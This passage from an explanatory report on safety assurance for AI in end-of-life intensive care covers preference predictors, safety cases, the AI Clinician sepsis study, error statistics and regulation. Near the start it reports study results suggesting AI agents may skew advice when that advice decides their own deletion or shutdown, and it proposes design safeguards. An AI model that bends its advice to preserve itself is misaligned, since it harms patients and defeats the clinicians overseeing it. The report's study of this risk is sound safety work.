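A fair test would also need a copy that had learned to obey stop commands without reading anything about death or acceptance. Otherwise, the researchers couldn't tell whether the model's stance had changed its advice or it had just picked up a way of talking about endings. They should check the facts each copy gives as well as its recommendations, because an overly gentle description of dying could steer a patient even if the model never told her what to choose.

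### Keeping the two endings apart

Even without such an effect, a system's use can end when the patient's treatment ends or the patient dies. Software that controls the woman's ventilator is no longer used for her once her ventilation ends, and the hospital might delete her preference predictor when she dies. If either system also advised on whether to continue her treatment, its advice would affect its own future. The SurvAIval results suggest that this could distort the advice of some AI agents, particularly if they had information that they would be deleted.

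Designers can remove most of this conflict. The software that runs the ventilator shouldn't also advise on whether to withdraw it. The hospital can delete preference predictors on a fixed schedule, regardless of what they recommend, and keep that schedule out of their prompts. Developers who train a model to accept shutdown can use plain examples about computers and avoid texts about dying people.

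The bedside controls should be separate too. A button marked "stop automatic control" should leave the ventilator running at safe settings and call for help. It should never share a label, menu or confirmation screen with an order to withdraw ventilation, which has to come from the person with authority to decide. A nurse who sees the software behaving strangely can then stop it immediately without worrying that she might be ending the patient's life.

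## What safety assurance requires

Before using any of these systems in the woman's care, the hospital has to judge whether its combined precautions are enough. Industries such as rail and nuclear power make this judgment with a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use and setting. A list of test results isn't a safety case, because it doesn't show which danger each test addresses or which dangers nobody tested for.

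*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) sets out a six-stage method for assuring the safety of software that learns from data. Developers define the system's role, turn the dangers into measurable requirements, check the data, train the model, test it against the requirements, and test it again in its real setting. Each stage comes with a template for the safety argument, so a reader can trace any requirement back to the harm it is meant to prevent. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning* adds healthcare-specific considerations.

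### A safety case for the preference predictor

Suppose the hospital wants a preference predictor that estimates how likely a patient is to have accepted a treatment and quotes any relevant passages from her records. The predictor's safety case starts with its intended use. It is for adults in this intensive care unit who lack capacity and have no advance directive that settles the decision. The senior doctor sees the output, and the family can see it if they wish. Nobody uses it in an emergency, and no hospital rule makes its estimate binding.

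The central claim is that a patient is no more likely to receive or lose life-sustaining treatment against her wishes when the predictor is used in this way than under current practice. The claim is comparative because current practice also goes wrong. Either the husband or the daughter must already be mistaken about what the patient would want.

The next step is to look for hazards. The University of York's *2.6 Handling change during operation* advises hospitals to describe how care actually works, then identify how a patient could be harmed and how the AI could contribute. The table gives a short version of this analysis for the predictor.

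| Hazard | Controls | Evidence needed | Remaining doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| The record is wrong or outdated | Quote each passage with its date and source; ask the family whether it still holds | Tests with misfiled and outdated notes planted in practice records | She may have changed her mind without telling anyone |
| The estimate is miscalibrated | Check calibration for each group of patients; give no estimate for kinds of patients or decisions nobody has tested | Comparison with the answers of people who can still decide | Answers to hypothetical questions may differ from real choices |
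| Doctors or relatives rely on it too much | Have them record their own views before they see the estimate | Simulated family meetings in which some estimates are wrong | People may become less careful after months of use |
| It fails when the family needs it | Show clearly that it is unavailable; keep a decision process that works without it | Practice sessions with the tool switched off | Staff may stop searching the records themselves |

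Rough estimates can show whether the controls are strong enough. Suppose that in 1,000 uses, an outdated statement is the strongest evidence in 40 cases. Seeing the date prompts the doctor or family to question 30 of those statements, and three of the remaining ten lead to the wrong decision. If the hospital's limit is fewer than one such error per 1,000 uses, showing the date is not enough. People would have to question at least 37 of the 40 statements to meet that limit, assuming that three in ten of the unquestioned statements still led to the wrong decision.

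The target error rate is a value judgment, like the cut-off for calling treatment futile. A hospital might accept more errors that prolong treatment by a week than errors that end it too soon, so the safety case should set a separate limit for each. Patients and families should have a say in those limits because they bear the consequences.

This safety case would fail on current evidence because no published study has tested a preference predictor's calibration on decisions like this woman's. The hospital could still make a narrower case for running the tool on live records without showing anyone its estimates. A safety case can also mislead if the people preparing it look only for evidence in the tool's favour, so someone who gains nothing from the tool's approval should look for hazards they missed.

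### What the AI Clinician study found

In *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*, Festor, Jia and colleagues (2022) applied parts of the York method to the AI Clinician, the prototype that suggests treatment for patients with sepsis. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* reports that the software learned from 17,083 intensive care patients in Boston. It divides each patient's stay into four-hour blocks, assigns each block to one of 750 states, and suggests doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure.

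The software used reinforcement learning to search past treatment decisions for the choices that led to the highest total reward. The developers rewarded it if the patient was alive after 90 days and penalized it if the patient had died. Neither signal directly indicated which individual doses were dangerous.

Festor and colleagues therefore worked with expert clinicians to define four hazards:

- leaving very low blood pressure untreated, with no blood-pressure drug and little or no fluid
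- giving the maximum dose of the drug to a patient whose blood pressure is already high
- giving no fluid to a patient with low blood pressure and signs of too little fluid
- giving fluid at the maximum rate to a patient who has already accumulated more than ten litres

The researchers compared the software's choices with what doctors had done at 984,269 points in the records. Doctors had made one of the four unsafe choices at about 2.2% of these points, and the original software would have done so at 2.0%. The researchers then retrained the software with a penalty of 30 for each unsafe choice, a value chosen by trial and error. The software's rate fell to 1.9%, 12% lower than the doctors' rate.

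The improvement is modest, but the method is useful because it let Festor and colleagues count unsafe doses and reduce them. It doesn't show that patients would have done better, because they did not assess the outcomes of the safe and unsafe choices or test the software in the field. They call their approach necessary but not sufficient.

A result from Festor and colleagues shows how hard it is to define a hazard near the end of life. Doctors had left very low blood pressure untreated 53.7% of the time. That rate is high enough that some of those choices were probably deliberate. Festor and colleagues suggest that doctors may have tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. They tried to exclude patients whose doctors had limited or withdrawn treatment, but they acknowledge that some dying patients remained in the data. Leaving those patients' blood pressure untreated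 may have been good care, but the researchers counted it as unsafe and trained the software to avoid it.

The same could happen to the woman on the ventilator. If her doctors and family agreed to stop life-sustaining treatment and keep her comfortable, software like this would still recommend drugs to raise her blood pressure. Its safety case would need to state that staff must switch it off, or give it a different goal, when the aim of a patient's care changes.

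### From old records to live patients

Evidence for a clinical system usually builds up in stages, starting with tests on old records. These tests are cheap and put no patient at risk. They can show how well a model ranks patients, whether its probabilities are calibrated, and whether it fails particular groups, but not how doctors or families would respond to it. If the model predicts death, the outcomes in the records also partly reflect earlier decisions to stop treatment. A model that predicts patients' wishes is hard to check because the records rarely show what a patient wanted.

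Someone other than the developer should repeat these tests. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* describes a sepsis model sold by Epic, the health record company. Hospitals were already using the model widely when an independent test found that it detected only 33% of cases and that 12% of its alerts were correct.

The next stage is silent running, in which the software processes live records but nobody treating the patient sees its output. This can reveal faults that don't show up in old, cleaned data, such as test results that arrive too late or notes filed under the wrong patient. It also shows how often the tool would produce an estimate. Because nobody acts on the output, its predictions can't be self-fulfilling, although doctors' decisions still affect who survives.

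During silent running, a tool that searches records might find a note in which the woman had clearly refused long-term ventilation, and which her doctors had never seen. Hiding the note from them to protect the study would be wrong. The hospital could have an independent clinician read any such passages and pass on the important ones, while keeping the software's estimates hidden.

Simulation can test how people use an AI tool without risking a patient's life. The University of York's *Safety of the AI clinician* describes a study of what led 40 doctors of varying seniority to trust or question the software's suggestions in a realistic mock intensive care unit. A hospital could stage a family meeting in the same way, with actors as relatives and a prediction tool that is sometimes wrong. Because the actors would not be grieving, the hospital would learn more about doctors than about families.

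A controlled trial is the best way to test whether the tool changes care. Even an alert that only gives information can do harm. Festor and colleagues cite a randomised trial of kidney injury alerts that showed possible harm in some settings. Without random assignment, a benefit is hard to interpret. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* reports that, with a sepsis alert called TREWS, hospital mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians acted on an alert within three hours than when alerts went unaddressed. But some of the unaddressed alerts may have concerned dying patients whom doctors had good reason not to treat aggressively.

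Mortality is a poor main outcome for a trial of a preference predictor, since a rise in deaths could mean that doctors respected more refusals. Researchers could instead measure how often the medical team found a documented wish, how many disputes needed outside help, and how relatives felt about the decision six months later. Asking survivors whether their treatment matched their wishes would miss anyone who died because of an error.

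Trials are too small to detect rare errors. With standard statistical settings, a trial would need about 2,300 patients in each group to detect a rise in grave errors from 1% to 2%, and about 23,500 to detect a rise from 0.1% to 0.2%. Both numbers would be larger if the trial assigned whole hospitals to use the tool or not, because patients in the same hospital tend to receive similar care.

Monitoring after release can cover far more patients than testing before release. York's guidance tells hospitals to decide how often staff check the system, what trends they look for, and when they must ask a senior colleague. For software that acts on its own, it recommends a soft limit, which warns that a person may soon have to take over, and a hard limit, which the system must never exceed. It also tells hospitals to review near misses and consider whether each one changes the safety case.

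Near misses are especially valuable when an error could lead to a death. If a patient's daughter notices that a message the software quoted as evidence of her mother's wishes was actually about her grandmother, the hospital learns about the fault before it leads to a death. If nobody notices, the patient's death will look like the result of her illness, so hospitals should also review a random sample of deaths. Reviewers should first judge the evidence of each patient's wishes without seeing the software's estimate. They could find misfiled notes and ignored statements, but for many patients they would still not know the right answer.

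### How many cases without an error are enough

A hospital might use a tool for 100 patients, find no grave errors and conclude that it is safe. The rule of three shows how little that proves. If the true error rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no errors in *n* independent cases is:

(1 − *p*)^*n*

To be 95% confident that the rate is below *p*, the hospital needs enough cases to make this chance no higher than 5%. Solving for *n* gives:

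*n* = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − *p*) ≈ 3 ÷ *p*

Showing with 95% confidence that an AI system's error rate is below 1 in 1,000 takes 2,995 cases without an error, or about 3,000. If one error occurs, the number of cases needed rises to about 4,700. More generally, after *n* cases without an error, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. After 100 such cases, it could be 3%, or 30 errors per 1,000 patients.

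An intensive care unit with 60 suitable patients a year would need 50 years to collect 3,000 cases. Twenty such units working together would need two and a half years. The same assurance for a minority group that made up a tenth of patients would require 3,000 cases from that group alone, which would take the 20 units 25 years.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent. Ten estimates for the same woman on ten days are not independent, because one misfiled note could make all ten wrong. A large dataset can therefore contain far fewer independent cases than data points. The 984,269 data points in the AI Clinician study, for example, came from a database of just over 60,000 intensive care admissions, so many of them describe the same patients.

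The most serious difficulty in assuring safety in end-of-life care is that reviewers must be able to recognise errors. Suppose they notice only half of the grave ones. After 3,000 cases in which they found none, the hospital could be confident only that the true rate was below 1 in 500, and it would need 6,000 such cases to show that the rate was below 1 in 1,000. If reviewers can't recognise errors among patients who died, no number of cases will be enough.

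A hospital shouldn't rely only on counting a preference predictor's errors to show that the predictor is safe enough to make decisions. The hospital can reduce the harm an undetected error would do, for example by showing the evidence behind an estimate and requiring a person to decide. These measures still wouldn't justify a claim that fewer than 1 in 1,000 decisions go wrong.

### What language models add

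A language model may give different answers to the same question, unlike a conventional prognostic model, which gives the same answer whenever staff enter the same data. Testing a language model once per patient therefore isn't enough. Developers should repeat each question, reword it and change the order of the evidence. *The IMPACT framework for evaluating generative AI in critical care* (Yeh, Shih and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which earlier models were too sensitive to the order of clinical information.

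How often a model repeats an answer can also be mistaken for the probability that the answer is right. If a model predicts 70 times out of 100 that the woman would refuse ventilation, that shows only how consistently the model responds, not a 70% chance that she would have refused. A model that had misread one message might give the same wrong answer all 100 times.

A company that hosts a model may update it without telling the hospital, and 3,000 error-free cases with the old version would not establish the new version's error rate. The hospital's contract should fix the version and require notice of any change. After an update, staff should rerun a stored set of test cases and return to silent running if the answers differ in ways that could affect care.

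A model's written reasoning is also weak evidence of what produced its answer, because it often leaves out factors that influenced it. A predictor might cite the woman's email about her mother's ventilator when its answer depended on the woman's own age and religion.

Testers can check whether an email influenced the model's estimate by removing the email, or replacing it with one that expresses the opposite view, and asking again. If the estimate barely changes when the email is removed, the email probably had little influence, although other messages might contain the same information. A hospital learns more from these tests than from a fluent explanation, and the tests work even when the model shows no reasoning.

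The IMPACT framework is meant to standardise how clinicians judge generative AI's advice in intensive care. Its name stands for six qualities: integration, mastery, precision, applicability, comprehensiveness and timeliness. They are divided into 21 narrower items, such as whether the advice is accurate, expresses uncertainty, balances benefits and harms, and takes account of the patient's values.

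Yeh and colleagues developed the framework with 58 panellists from 12 countries and regions, 42 of whom voted on the final items. They kept an item only if at least 70% of voters called it necessary and at least 80% called it relevant. All 42 called accuracy necessary. Patient-centred care was among the three retained items with the least agreement. The panel dropped an item about offering alternative options, which Yeh and colleagues thought overlapped with other items.

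The panel included no patients, carers or members of the public, and those results might have been different if patients had taken part. For the woman's family, her values and the alternatives to ventilation are central. Most of the panel's voters, 25 of 42, were from Taiwan.

The framework could still help a hospital compare the quality of written advice. In a separate study that Yeh and colleagues describe, eight clinicians using a scoring system based on the framework gave similar marks to the same reports. Their agreement doesn't show that high-scoring advice helps patients, and nobody has yet linked the scores to outcomes. A convincing but invented account of what the woman wanted might score well on clarity and sensitivity, and the raters might have no way to check it.

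### What official rules require

Official rules depend heavily on what the software's maker says it is for. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. Since 2016, US law has excluded software that advises clinicians if it meets four conditions, which FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains:

- it does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or monitors
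- it displays or analyses medical information
- it supports a health professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment, without replacing the professional's judgment
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation and so avoid relying mainly on the software

Software that forecasts the woman's recovery from her EEG or brain scan fails the first condition, so FDA treats it as a device. Forecasts based on other records are harder to classify. *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (Faruq and Deoras, 2026), a March presentation on the guidance, contrasts two examples. FDA does not intend to enforce device rules for software that helps with planning by estimating the risk of death 90 days and one year after a lung transplant. It does intend to oversee software that uses near real-time measurements to predict death in hospital and guide urgent treatment,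 because doctors would have too little time to check it.

An alert like Penn's, which predicts death within six months to prompt a conversation, seems closer to the transplant example. It would still have to give doctors enough information to review the basis for its prediction, which is harder when the prediction uses hundreds of variables.

FDA's guidance gives no example of a preference predictor. The maker of one could argue that it isn't a device because predicting a choice is not diagnosing or treating a disease. If FDA disagreed, whether device rules apply could depend on who reads the output, because the exclusion from those rules covers advice to health professionals but not to patients or caregivers. The same predictor might therefore be exempt when it advises a doctor but not when it advises the husband, who makes the decision in Salt Lake City.

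A P4 would have difficulty qualifying for the exclusion even if only doctors used it. Well-understood and accepted sources must support the relevance of its data to patient care, and such support is doubtful for a patient's social media posts. Doctors must also be able to review the basis of its advice, but nobody can reliably trace a fine-tuned model's answer to particular messages it was trained on. A tool that only finds and quotes the patient's medical notes would have a better chance of qualifying.

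The regulatory gap is larger for general chatbots. The law firm Frier Levitt points out that the guidance doesn't directly address medical chatbots. The FDA (2026) published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI in August and asked for comments, but it has not yet issued rules based on the paper. According to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the paper proposes judging risk by how independently a device acts and how serious a wrong output would be. A preference predictor would act with little independence, but a wrong output would be very serious.

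According to Morrison Foerster's *4 questions about the FDA’s approach to generative AI* (2026), the paper also suggests that developers of the general-purpose models inside medical products could voluntarily give FDA information about them, which the agency would keep confidential. This could help FDA assess a device, but hospitals would still need to be notified of updates separately.

The European Union's Medical Devices Regulation covers software whose maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis, prognosis or treatment. If the software informs treatment decisions that could cause death, it belongs to the highest risk class and needs an outside assessment before sale. A device that uses AI and needs such an assessment also counts as high-risk under the EU's AI Act. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and evidence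 of accuracy.

Those duties do not apply yet. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the stand-alone uses that the Act lists and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. MedTech Europe's *News AI Digital Health Newsletter* confirms that the August 2028 date applies to medical technologies, which already have to comply with device law and will then have to comply with the AI Act as well.

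How the high-risk rules apply to AI medical devices could still change. The law firm Taylor Wessing considers it settled that these devices fall under the rules, but Osborne Clarke's *Digital Regulation* describes a separate European Commission proposal that would stop the rules from applying to medical devices directly. The July amendment made a similar change for machinery, as SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* explains.

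A preference predictor could fall outside both EU device law and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems. Device law doesn't cover it if it has no medical purpose in the legal sense. The AI Act's list of stand-alone high-risk uses includes emergency patient triage but not predicting what a patient would choose. The hospital would still have to follow data protection law when it used her messages, but complying with that law wouldn't show whether the predictions are accurate enough for a decision about life support.

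England's clinical safety standards come closest to requiring a safety case like the one in the table. DCB0129 applies to makers of health IT, and DCB0160 to the organisations that use it. Both require a hazard log and a clinical safety case. 8fold Governance describes the York method as aligned with these standards by design. The standards apply whether or not the software is a medical device, so a predictor that a London hospital bought or built for patient care should fall under them. However, they don't require a regulator to approve the safety case before the hospital uses the tool.

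| Rules | Preference predictor | General chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| US device law and FDA guidance | Unclear; more likely a device if it advises the family or uses personal messages | Usually outside unless its maker intends a medical use; FDA is still consulting on generative AI devices |
| EU device law | Only if its maker intends a medical purpose; then probably in the highest risk class | Usually outside unless its maker intends a medical purpose |
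| EU AI Act's high-risk duties | From 2 August 2028 if it is a medical device that needs outside assessment; otherwise probably not | Usually outside, though other parts of the Act apply |
| England's clinical safety standards | Yes, if a health organisation uses it for care | Yes, if a health organisation adopts it for care; not if a relative opens it at home |

The chatbot column describes the most likely way for AI to enter this woman's case today. Her daughter could paste ten years of messages into a chatbot that evening and ask what her mother would have wanted. No hospital would have tested the answer, and her father might not know that her new certainty came from a chatbot. Doctors can ask families whether they have used a chatbot this way and offer to go through the original messages with them.

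Regulators know the rules are incomplete. RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI* reports that US and UK officials discussed their efforts to develop rules better suited to generative AI at a conference in Boston in October 2026. Better rules for medical devices would still not cover chatbots that aren't sold as medical devices.

### Whether strict requirements would delay help for families

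Families already make these decisions, often badly and with great distress. In studies, surrogates correctly predict patients' choices only about two-thirds of the time, yet no regulator requires them to provide a safety case. Supporters of preference predictors, whose arguments Refolo and colleagues review, hope the software could improve accuracy and ease the burden on relatives.

Delaying a predictor that works would also harm patients. If a predictor would reduce wrong decisions from 32 to 28 in every 100 and could be used for 1,000 patients a year, a three-year delay would mean 120 more patients receiving or losing treatment against their wishes. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce warns that poorly calibrated rules could delay patients' access to useful tools and discourage investment.

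Some delays may also add little safety. MedTech Europe (2026), an industry association, argued in response to an EU consultation that even August 2028 was unrealistic for complying with both device law and the AI Act, partly because many member states had yet to appoint the authorities involved. The association has an interest in lighter rules, but waiting for a member state to appoint an authority does not make a good product safer.

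The same arithmetic applies if the predictor makes decisions worse. If it increased wrong decisions from 32 to 36 in every 100, releasing it three years early would harm 120 patients, and hardly anyone would be able to tell. Current evidence doesn't establish whether a predictor would reduce or increase wrong decisions, since even the best Swiss model was only slightly more accurate than surrogates typically are.

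A husband's mistake in deciding for his spouse affects one patient, while a fault in widely used software could affect patients in hundreds of hospitals in the same way. The company that sells the software can also afford to test it, but a husband has no way to run a trial of his own judgment. It is therefore reasonable to hold the software to a higher standard, even if it is as accurate as he is on average.

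Safety requirements should depend on what the software does. Asking for 3,000 error-free cases before a tool may search a patient's notes would be excessive, since staff can check any passage it finds. The same standard would be too weak for software that could end ventilation, because nobody could be sure the 3,000 cases were free of errors. Regulators could reduce delay by accepting one set of evidence for overlapping laws, and hospitals could share the results of silent running.

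A record search could be ready for this family to use soonest. Its safety case would mainly have to show that it searches the right patient's records, quotes them accurately and makes clear that finding nothing doesn't mean she never expressed a wish. The tool that estimates what she would have chosen could keep running, with its estimates hidden from the family and clinicians, until there was better evidence for it.
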